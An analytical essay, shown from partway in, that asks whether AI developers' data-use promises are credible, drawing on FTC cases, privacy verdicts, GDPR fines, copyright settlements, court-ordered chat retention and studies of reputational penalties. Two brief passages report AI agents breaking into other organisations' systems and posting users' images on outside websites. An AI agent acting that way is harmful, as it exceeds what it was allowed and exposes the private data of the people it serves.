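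The current FTC seems less keen on deletion. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people viewed the deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though all options remained open. Hughes and Whitford (2026) point out in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. However, in January 2026 the agency finalised an order under which companies that had received drivers' data from General Motors must delete it.

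### The FTC's warnings to AI companies

In January 2024, FTC staff warned in *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments* that a company that sells access to its models may break the law if it secretly trains on customers' data after promising not to. This applies whether the promise appeared in the terms of service or an advertisement, and leaving out an important fact can be as deceptive as a false statement. The warning covers business customers as well as consumers. Taking a customer's commercially valuable information might also be an unfair method of competition, which gives some protection to a small firm that can't afford to sue.

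In a second post, in February 2024, the FTC warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it started training on customers' data and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its policy. The post cited two earlier cases. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, with changing its policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them. In 2023 it made a similar charge against a genetic testing company.

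Anthropic's 2025 change of consumer terms seems to fall outside this warning, because it notified users with a pop-up and excluded old chats from training unless users resumed them. A developer would face much greater legal risk if it edited an obscure help page, without emailing customers, so that it could train on chats it had already stored.

Both warnings were apparently still online in mid-2026, after a change of government. In 2025 the FTC removed more than 300 posts from its website, most of them from Lina Khan's time as chair, and later took down at least three more about AI. Neither warning is among the three named in Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. In May 2026, Freeman and Bowling still listed the February post as guidance for companies.

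The posts were never binding, however. They set out the staff's view of section 5, but whether the agency will act on that view matters more. The agency will probably act when a company breaks a promise. When the FTC announced the OkCupid case, its consumer protection chief said that it "enforces the privacy promises that companies make". Action against quiet revisions is less certain, because such a case may rest on unfairness, which Republican commissioners tend to invoke sparingly. Lawyers writing on Mondaq thought that the agency's interest in the use of personal information for training had waned in 2025.

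### The FTC's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, after AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to produce documents. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC also planned to make executives testify.

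The inquiry at least partly covers data use. According to Curi's source, the FTC's demands focus on possible consumer protection violations and mainly concern security incidents and safeguards, but the FTC also asked for marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. The FTC confirmed that it was investigating possible consumer protection violations but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency has not publicly accused either company of breaking a data-use promise.

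One of the incidents does involve customers' data. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on other companies' websites at least 53 times. According to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026), the agents had taken the images from a training dataset that included consumers' prompts. No intruder was involved, so this was not a security breach in the usual sense. Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on what it had told those users about sharing. If its statements were misleading, OpenAI could not defend itself under section 5 by showing that nobody at the company had intended the images to get out.

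On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. The suit relies on consumer protection laws that states could also use against a false promise about data.

### Private suits and the verdict against Google

Customers can also sue for invasion of privacy, as Google's users did in *Rodriguez v. Google*. The plaintiffs said Google had told them that switching off a setting called Web & App Activity would stop it from collecting their data. But Google's Firebase software, which other companies build into their apps, kept sending Google information about what people did in those apps. On 3 September 2025, a San Francisco jury awarded the users $425.7 million. According to PPC Land (2025), the jury found that Google had invaded their privacy under California law but rejected a separate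 claim under a state computer crime law.

The plaintiffs had to show that the collection was "highly offensive". Google argued that this varied from person to person, noting that the lead plaintiff, Anibal Rodriguez, had testified that he did not mind most of the collection, according to the Daily Journal's *Google seeks class decertification; class seeks disgorgement after $425M verdict*. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed. The users mainly argued that collecting data after promising not to was offensive in itself, and he held that they could prove this for everyone at once, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Stuck With $425.7 Million Verdict in Privacy-Switch Case* (2026). His reasoning could help people who opted out of AI training, since a developer that ignored the setting would have broken the same promise to all of them.

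Users who want to sue over a broken data promise may first have to get past an arbitration clause. OpenAI's consumer terms have forced users into arbitration, while Google's general terms do not. Even when users can go to court, the outcome is hard to predict. In one case Google agreed to delete data collected in Chrome's Incognito mode but paid users no damages, and in another a judge refused to let users sue as a group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*.

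The award in *Rodriguez* comes to about $4.34 for each of the 98 million people in the class. The plaintiffs had asked for $31 billion. After the verdict, they also asked the judge to make Google give up $2.36 billion, which Courthouse News reports they called a "conservative approximation" of its profits from the data. The judge refused, and he also declined to order Google to change its practices, according to The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026). If the plaintiffs' estimate was right, the damages were 18 per cent of Google's profits from the data, and taking the data would have been profitable even if Google had been certain of losing the case. But the estimate was the plaintiffs' own, and the jury had advised against making Google give up profits.

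The case was also slow. The class period began in 2016, the users sued in 2020, and Google still had not paid six years later. In late August 2026, the judge refused for a second time to overturn the verdict, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026). Google denies wrongdoing and has said it will appeal. Delay reduces the effective cost of a penalty, since at 10 per cent interest a company can cover a dollar due in nine years by setting aside 42 cents today.

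### European data protection law

European law gives customers more rights on paper. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must have a legal basis for using personal data, tell people why it is collecting the data, and not use the data for incompatible purposes. Secretly training on the chats of people who had opted out would almost certainly be illegal, whether or not the promise was part of a contract. People can complain to a regulator or sue for compensation, which can cover distress if they prove it.

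Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for a first offence. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $800 million, four times the legal cost in the first example. Regulators can also order a company to stop using data or to erase it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said in December 2024 that regulators could in some cases order the deletion of an AI model developed with unlawfully processed data.

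In the best-known attempt to fine an AI developer under these rules, the Italian data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The authority had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis and did not properly inform people. It also objected to OpenAI's failure to report a security breach to it and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period in question. The annulment shows that an announced fine may never be paid, but the case was not about a broken promise to customers, so it doesn't show that a developer could break one safely.

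The GDPR covers only information about people, so a firm whose program code ended up in a model may have no claim under it. When a company has its European headquarters in Ireland, as many large technology companies do, the Irish regulator usually leads any case that affects several countries. Other regulators can object to its draft decisions, which adds delay.

### Securities law

A listed company that breaks a data-use promise may also have misled its investors. Alphabet, which owns Google, might tell shareholders that it honours its customers' privacy settings, or warn that it "could" face claims over data misuse that it knows has already happened. Investors who bought shares at an inflated price can sue if the price falls when the truth comes out.

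Shareholder suits can involve much larger sums than consumer cases. If a company worth $1 trillion lost 2 per cent of its value on news of a breach, its shareholders would lose $20 billion, though only those who had bought shares while the truth was hidden could claim. They would have to show that the company made a false statement that mattered to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the falsehood caused their loss. A vague remark about valuing privacy would probably not be enough.

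Customers receive nothing from such a suit, and it helps them only by giving the company another reason to be honest. That reason is weaker because the company or its insurers usually pay any settlement, so the cost falls largely on current shareholders rather than on the managers who approved the breach.

### Whether the law makes the promises credible

The strongest reason to think the law makes data-use promises credible is that a developer cannot predict the penalty for breaking one. OkCupid paid nothing, but Google faces a bill of more than $400 million and Everalbum had to delete its models. A European regulator could in principle fine a large developer 4 per cent of its revenue. A cautious company might keep its promises to avoid the worst of these outcomes, even if the typical one is mild. Legal cases also inform customers. Before the FTC filed its complaint, OkCupid users had only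 a newspaper article and the company's denial. The complaint gave them a detailed account of who had sent the photos and why, which might make some of them leave.

In actual cases, though, the law is slow and a first offence usually costs the company little. The charge against OkCupid came more than a decade after the transfer, and the damages against Google, if it ever pays them, may be less than it earned from the data. A company racing to build better AI has even less reason to worry about a penalty that will come in the 2030s. All these legal routes also depend on somebody discovering the breach.

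The law therefore gives a large business customer good reason to rely on a specific promise in a negotiated contract. A consumer has much less reason to rely on a promise, unless the developer is already under an FTC order or the consumer lives in Europe and has a regulator willing to act. Small firms are again in the worst position, because their losses are often too small for a lawyer to take the case.

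Legal liability also affects what companies are willing to promise. After the OkCupid case, ArentFox Schiff advised businesses to avoid statements such as "we never" unless they were sure the statements were true and would remain so until the next policy update. Companies that follow this advice will write vaguer policies, which are harder to break and tell customers less. But a developer that makes an absolute promise takes a legal risk, as Anthropic did when it said that it "never will" train on business data without explicit permission. Customers can therefore reasonably give such a statement more weight than a promise to take privacy seriously.

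## What disputes with outsiders show about promises to customers

A small firm that can neither check a developer's promise nor afford to sue over it may judge the developer by how it behaves elsewhere. The best-documented behaviour is towards outsiders, people harmed by a company they have no dealings with, such as authors whose books it copied. Willison describes a common belief that OpenAI trains on everything its users type, whatever it has promised them. The copyright lawsuits against AI companies are an obvious reason to believe this.

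### From copied books to customers' data

The inference has four steps:

1. AI companies copied books and articles without the owners' permission.
2. They knew that this might be illegal, but they wanted the data.
3. When the owners objected, the companies fought them in court.
4. A company that treats owners like this would treat customers the same way, so it would secretly train on their data after promising not to.

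The companies mostly admit the copying and argue that it was lawful. Fighting in court shows little by itself, since a company that believes it obeyed the law will also defend itself. How much these disputes show about promises to customers therefore depends on what the companies knew, and on whether they would treat customers as they treated the owners of the copied work.

The argument that a developer's treatment of outsiders predicts its treatment of customers is most persuasive when it concerns legal risk. A company that knowingly took books from an illegal source, because the legal one was slow or expensive, has shown how it weighs the law against its need for data. Customers' private code and documents may tempt it even more than the books did.

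Defenders of the companies can reply that the copying broke no promise to the authors. The law on training was also unsettled, whereas deceiving customers is plainly illegal. And the authors were not paying for the service, so the companies risked few sales by harming them.

The point about sales matters most for a company that cares only about money. In the first example for the incentive formula, discovery cost the company $1 billion, of which $0.8 billion came from customers leaving. Statistical studies would have to establish whether customers also leave over harm to outsiders. If they don't, discovery of such harm would cost the company only the $0.2 billion in legal costs. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, copying books would then be profitable if it gained the company more than $0.06 billion, while breaking a promise to customers would have to gain it more than $0.3 billion.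 A company that stood to gain $0.1 billion either way would copy the books and keep its promise.

But that assumes customers are as likely as authors to discover a breach. If customers have only a 5 per cent chance of discovering one, the threshold for breaking the promise falls to $50 million, and the same company would do both.

### The authors' case against Anthropic

Anthropic is a good test case because a judge examined its internal messages and ruled on much of what it did. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company in August 2024. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts.

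Early in 2021, within weeks of Anthropic's founding, its cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, which contained 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and in July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. According to Alsup, the company knew all of them were pirated. It could have bought books from many places but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

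Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the copies. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. He asked major publishers about licences, let the talks lapse, then bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

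The legal question was whether this was fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. Alsup reached different answers for different copies:

| What Anthropic did | Alsup's ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models on books | Fair use | Training served a very different purpose from reading, and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books |
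| Scanned printed books it had bought | Fair use | One digital copy replaced one paper copy, and nobody outside the company received it |
| Built a permanent library of pirated books | Not fair use | The company kept books it did not train on, and each pirated copy took the place of one it could have bought |

The authors had also complained that AI would flood the market with competing books. Alsup rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

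Judge Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* reports that Anthropic said it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle, with more than $1 trillion at stake. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Alsup gave preliminary approval that September and then retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

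The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms. The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. By April 2026, owners had filed claims for 91.3 per cent of the works. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The owners gave up their claims over past copying and training but can still sue over anything Claude produces and over the company's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

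Several authors objected that the sum was too small. Martínez-Olguín replied that the objectors had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are suing separately. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals, two by law firms over fees and one by an author unhappy with the terms. In November the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, as expected to go out in the week of the 23rd.

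Whether the pirated books went into Claude is less clear than some news reports suggest. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) says Anthropic used them to train the chatbot. Alsup wrote that Anthropic trained various models on parts of all three pirate collections. But in the settlement, Anthropic stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it released commercially. Alsup's account and Anthropic's can both be true if Anthropic used those books only in models it never released commercially. The statement doesn't mention Books3, which the settlement doesn't cover. The authors have to take Anthropic's word for what it trained on, much as customers do, though lying in a court settlement would be very risky.

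### Whether the law was merely unsettled

That the law was unsettled is a good defence for training. No court had ruled on the question when Anthropic began, and Alsup decided it in the company's favour. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, though he said that training on books without permission would often be illegal. Dozens of other cases are pending, so the question is still open.

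The defence is much weaker for the pirated library. Alsup doubted that any company could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought one, even if it used the copy for training and then deleted it. Anthropic's lawyer conceded at the hearing that a research purpose doesn't entitle anyone to take whatever textbook they want. Employees also became less enthusiastic about pirated books "for legal reasons", so they can't have thought the downloads were clearly legal.

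Anthropic argued, however, that the downloads were a step towards training and that a court should judge them by that purpose. Chhabria accepted a version of this argument for Meta's downloads. Alsup also gave his account of the piracy before any trial. Anthropic had asked for a ruling without one, so he had to accept the authors' version of the facts, and the case settled before a jury could test it.

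Even so, the most natural reading is that Anthropic knowingly took a serious legal risk to save time and money. It was probably a bad bargain, since the settlement works out to about $214 for each of the seven million pirated copies, far more than a second-hand paperback costs.

This is good evidence that Anthropic has been willing to take legal risks, and it should worry customers somewhat. Most customers suing over a broken data promise have to prove that they lost money, but authors don't, because copyright law sets a minimum payment for each work. If the threat of copyright damages didn't stop Anthropic from pirating books, the weaker legal threat from customers might not stop it from misusing their data.

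Anthropic downloaded all three collections before it released Claude in March 2023, when it had no chatbot customers to lose. A new company with few assets also has less to fear from a lawsuit, because it can't pay more than it has. Anthropic now depends on businesses that send it confidential data, so it would lose far more by breaking a promise. It also switched from pirating books to buying them, which suggests that it responds to legal risk when it takes the risk seriously. But it kept the pirated copies after it had customers, so being a new company explains only part of its conduct.

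The case is less informative about honesty, because copying a book without permission wrongs the author but doesn't involve telling her something false. The closest evidence about candour is Anthropic's conduct in court. Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* accuses the company of having "dodged discovery" about its other uses of the library, and notes that it took back a spreadsheet showing which data had gone into which models. Lawyers often resist disclosure, so this is weak evidence of dishonesty, but it does suggest that a customer who asked the same question would learn little.

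Alsup also found that the library had no internal controls on access or use, and that hundreds of engineers could copy from it. A company that handled books this way could still be careful with customers' prompts, but business customers would be right to ask who can open their files.

How much this should change a customer's mind depends on how many promise-keeping companies would also have pirated books. Suppose that half of all developers would break a data promise if doing so were profitable, and that 90 per cent of those would use pirated books, as would 60 per cent of the rest, because they see authors and customers differently. A customer who learns that a developer used pirated books should then raise the estimated chance of a broken promise from 50 to 60 per cent. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones give a modest change, because more than one company used pirated books.

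### The orders to keep and hand over ChatGPT conversations

In other disputes, a company opposes outsiders who want its customers' data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by using its articles. The companies deny this. The case is now part of a group of 16 copyright lawsuits in New York, according to the National Law Review (2026).

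The news companies wanted to see whether ChatGPT had given people their articles. In May 2025 they asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to stop OpenAI from deleting chats, and she agreed within a day. According to the news report *OpenAI confronts user panic over court-ordered retention of ChatGPT logs*, she thought people who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence.

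OpenAI objected that nobody had shown that such users were more likely to delete their chats. *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that the company also denied destroying any data because of the lawsuit. In a letter quoted in Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, OpenAI complained that it was "forced to jettison its commitment" to let users control their data, and said complying would take months of engineering.

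OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but by then it was fighting the New York Times over old ones. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size when the Times wanted 120 million, but it then objected to handing over all of it. It offered instead to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles and to provide general figures on ChatGPT use. It argued that nearly all the other chats were irrelevant to the case.

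Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on 7 November 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that she considered the chats relevant both to the alleged infringement and to OpenAI's defence that the Times had manipulated ChatGPT into reciting articles. Ordinary users' chats could help to show whether ChatGPT also recited articles without manipulation. Wang thought that removing names, passwords and other identifying details, along with a court order restricting access, would protect users' privacy.

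OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused in early December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI then appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI says it complied.

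In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million records of ChatGPT's output. The records predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In late 2026, the court in the main case had not yet decided whether training on the articles was lawful. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the court dismissed some of the claims in August, and OpenAI filed its arguments on fair use in September.

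### When a company cannot keep a deletion promise

OpenAI had told users that it would permanently remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but for more than four months it could not do so. If someone asked ChatGPT about a rash in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, following OpenAI's instructions, OpenAI kept a copy anyway. In October 2025, the company still held some data from April to September because The New York Times wanted it preserved, according to an update to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

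OpenAI's policy made an exception for data that the law required it to keep, so keeping the data did not break its promise. Most users probably gave that exception little thought. Most companies' deletion promises contain a similar one, and a company that left it out would still have to obey a court order. Whether customers' data will be deleted therefore depends on what a court could order, as well as on whether the company is honest.

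A court cannot order a company to produce data it never stored. The preservation order did not affect businesses that used OpenAI's API with zero data retention. It also did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, but only because Wang clarified on 27 May that she had not meant to include it. Consumers and small teams had neither protection. Chats that users had deleted well before the order were presumably gone too, so a short retention period protects customers from other people's lawsuits as well as from the developer.

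OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the preserved chats, and only to meet its legal obligations. If so, the order kept deleted chats from disappearing but did not give OpenAI new training data. Only the Times' outside lawyers and technical consultants received the 20 million chats, and they could not publish them. But even with names removed, a long conversation about a person's job, illness and divorce may identify her to anyone who knows her.

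### Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone

The best-known case of a technology company resisting such an order is Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016. The FBI had an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit so that the FBI could try every possible code.

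Apple refused. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued in an open letter to customers that the software would put every iPhone owner at risk, because governments or criminals could use it on other phones. The attacker's employer, San Bernardino County, owned this phone and had agreed to the search. Apple was therefore defending its other customers while acting against the wishes of this phone's owner.

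No higher court settled the question. The day before a hearing in March, the government said it might have found another way in, and a week later it announced it had unlocked the phone and dropped the case. A New York judge had meanwhile refused to make Apple unlock a different phone in a drug case.

Apple was in a stronger position than OpenAI because it had designed its product so that it did not have the passcode and could not read the phone. The government therefore had to ask it to build something new. OpenAI could read the chats, so the court only had to order it to keep them and hand them over. When Apple did hold readable data, it handed it over much as OpenAI eventually did, and it had already given the FBI the phone's older backups from its own servers.

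In November 2025 OpenAI said it was developing encryption that would make users' messages unreadable even to the company, except for serious safety cases that automated systems might pass to human reviewers. Building this would be better evidence of commitment than any court filing, because OpenAI would be giving up access to data it could otherwise use and could not later reverse that decision for old messages.

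### Self-interest and publicity

Critics suspected Apple and OpenAI of protecting themselves. The US Justice Department told the court that Apple's refusal seemed to come from concern for its "business model and public brand marketing strategy". Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said of the ChatGPT dispute that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes him and notes that the chats might contain key evidence of infringement.

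OpenAI had a selfish reason to resist, because it was the defendant and the chats might help the Times win. Its offer to hand over only the chats that a search identified as relevant would have protected users but also limited what the Times could find. Its public statements were also one-sided. The main text of its November post describes the production of the chats as a "demand" by the Times, although Wang had ordered it five days earlier. The post mentions a court order only in the questions and answers underneath.

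Willison thinks OpenAI's resistance to the order counts against the belief that it secretly trains on everything, but it does so only slightly. An honest company would fight an order that made it break its promises to users, but a company misusing their data would also fight, to keep outside lawyers from examining its records. OpenAI's claim that it would need months of engineering to stop deleting chats is slightly better evidence because it implies that the company really was deleting them, though this is also the company's own account.

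Apple's case is stronger evidence of a company being willing to make sacrifices for its customers. Nobody was suing Apple over the contents of the phone, so it had no evidence to hide. It also took an unpopular side in a terrorism case. In a Pew Research Center poll that month, 51 per cent of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent said it should not. Apple may still have expected to gain in the long run from a reputation for privacy, especially abroad, where customers might worry about the American government.

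Customers have little reason to care whether that was the motive. A company that fights for privacy to get publicity must believe that customers will reward it, and that belief also gives it a reason to keep its promises. OpenAI had similar commercial reasons. Willison called the preservation order a "massive competitive disadvantage" for the company, because paying API customers might move to a rival that could still delete their data. But publicity only motivates a company to behave well where people can see what it does. Apple and OpenAI fought in open court, with letters to the public, whereas secret training would happen out of sight, so nobody could applaud a company for refusing to do it.

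Anthropic does less well on the same test. OpenAI says that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in another copyright case, and that the Times and Judge Wang both cited this against OpenAI. The account comes from a rival, and Anthropic may have judged that it would lose. But if the account is accurate, Anthropic did less than OpenAI to protect its users' chats.

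The newspapers accuse OpenAI of taking their articles without permission, and OpenAI spent months trying to keep its users' chats from them. Readers could reach opposite conclusions about its honesty depending on which episode they considered. Both episodes fit a company that takes legal risks when outsiders bear the harm and is more careful when its customers can see what it does. Such a company would probably keep the data promises that customers can check. Its conduct towards newspapers is weak evidence of whether it would keep the others. The most direct evidence comes from companies that told their customers one thing and did another.

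## Whether customers punish harm done to other people

The copyright disputes suggest that a developer could take authors' work and still find it worthwhile to keep its promises to customers. This assumes that customers stay when a company harms other people. Economists have tested this assumption mostly with share prices, which reflect how much business investors expect a company to lose once its misconduct becomes public.

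### How to separate lost reputation from fines

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the company, so the researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market, often from about a year of earlier prices. Whatever the market does not explain is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ).

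Here *R* is the share's return that day, *R*ₘ is the market's return, *β* measures how strongly the share normally follows the market, and *α* is the share's usual return when the market's return is zero.

Suppose a regulator fines a bank worth £10 billion, whose shares have a *β* of 1.2 and an *α* of zero. On the day of the announcement, the market falls by 1 per cent and the bank's shares fall by 4 per cent. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that, so the abnormal return is −2.8 per cent, a loss of £280 million. If the bank has to pay a £30 million fine and £50 million in compensation, the remaining £200 million is its reputational penalty.

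This remainder is meant to represent lost future business, such as customers who leave or who stay only at a lower price. But it relies on investors' forecast of what customers will do, which may be wrong. It also includes any other losses they expect from the news, such as profit from a practice the bank now has to stop. To calculate it, the researcher needs to know exactly when the news came out and how much the bank had to pay.

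### Fines on British companies

In the United States, news of misconduct tends to come out in stages. Investors may hear of an investigation, then a charge, then a fine, then private lawsuits, sometimes over several years. In Britain, until about 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally said nothing about a case until they had finished it, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation together. Shareholders hardly ever sued afterwards.

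Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) used this in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They began with all 341 cases that the two bodies announced between 2001 and January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. From those 83 they dropped 28 because the news had leaked, seven because the amount of compensation was unclear, and eight because the company had changed owners or had other news that week. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases the company had harmed its customers or investors, usually by selling people unsuitable financial products or by telling shareholders bad news late. In the other 14 the victims were outsiders, and most of these companies had weak controls on money laundering or had failed to report their trades properly.

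The researchers measured abnormal returns from the day before each announcement to the day after. The averages, as a share of the company's value, were these:

| Who was harmed | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Outsiders (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | None | None |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |

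Armour and colleagues describe the reputational losses as nearly nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation combined. The fines were tiny, so even losses several times larger were modest. In the first example for the incentive formula, the company stood to lose a tenth of its future profits, which put the threshold for a profitable breach at $0.3 billion. If it stood to lose 2.31 per cent instead, the threshold would be about $0.12 billion, compared with $0.06 billion if no customers left. On these figures, customers' and investors' reactions roughly double the deterrent when they are the victims, but add nothing when the victims are outsiders.

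The result for outsiders rests on only 14 cases, so the data are still consistent with a true loss of up to 1.8 per cent. Half of the 14 were failures to report trades, which had no obvious victim. Customers might ignore such offences no matter who was harmed. But the fines in these cases were larger relative to the company, so the regulator apparently did not think the offences trivial.

The companies that harmed outsiders also included some very large banks, and large companies tended to lose a smaller share of their value. After the researchers adjusted for size, date, industry and the amount paid, the gap between the two groups shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5, but it was still unlikely to be due to chance.

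Lost profits from banned practices do not seem to explain the gap. Reputational penalties were similar for offences against customers and investors that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, and for those that did not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential information. That is mildly encouraging for anyone relying on a data-use promise. However, the comparison involves few companies, and the offences include harm to shareholders as well as to customers.

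### Pollution and false accounts

Pollution is a better test than badly reported trades because it can hurt many people who never bought anything from the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies accused of breaking environmental laws lost a significant amount of value, but only about as much as their legal penalties, which leaves little or nothing for lost reputation. A summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova says that the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 but had documented fines for only 148. The comparison with legal penalties therefore depends on less than a third of the sample.

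Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) nevertheless got the same result when they repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. They also found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent cases, in which share prices fell by less.

Companies that publish false accounts do much worse. Their shares are overpriced while investors believe the accounts and would fall anyway once the truth came out, so researchers must also subtract that fall to estimate the damage to reputation. Even after allowing for this, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, attribute two-thirds of the fall in value to lost reputation, and this reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. The result fits the British pattern, because the direct victims of false accounts are investors, who have dealings with the company.

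Share prices show only that investors expected customers to leave. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, often found reports that customers had ended or suspended their dealings with American companies accused of federal crimes. These reports are more direct evidence, although the customers may have left for other reasons, as some do at every company each year.

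Economists disagree about the size of these penalties. A study of ordinary corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses than most earlier work. Armour and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the losses were smaller because the lawsuits concerned less serious conduct. If so, the best-known multiples come from serious cases and would exaggerate the cost of a typical one.

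Event studies also leave out companies without listed shares and misconduct that nobody discovered. In the incentive formula, they help to estimate *s*, the share of business that a company loses after discovery, but not *p*, the chance of discovery.

### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

A boycott in early 2026 looks like an exception to the rule that customers ignore harm to outsiders. Anthropic had refused to agree that the US Department of War (the Pentagon) could use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 28 February, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, but a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT, and many moved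 to Claude.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), written for the app analytics company Sensor Tower, reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295 per cent higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before. If 1,000 people had removed the app on Friday, 3,950 would have done so on Saturday. We can't work out what share of users left from this increase without knowing how many people remove the app on a normal day. Removing the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a web browser.

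Sensor Tower's figures show a smaller change in use. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and by another 5 per cent on Sunday. Some of that may be a normal weekend dip, since Lee also reports that American daily users were down by only 2 per cent on the previous week. Visits to ChatGPT's website were 17 per cent lower on Sunday than a week earlier. By Monday, the app's daily users worldwide were rising again.

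Claude gained much more relative to its size. Its American downloads rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and 51 per cent on the Saturday. On 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Subscription spending through the app rose by about a quarter on each of the first two days, so some new users were willing to pay.

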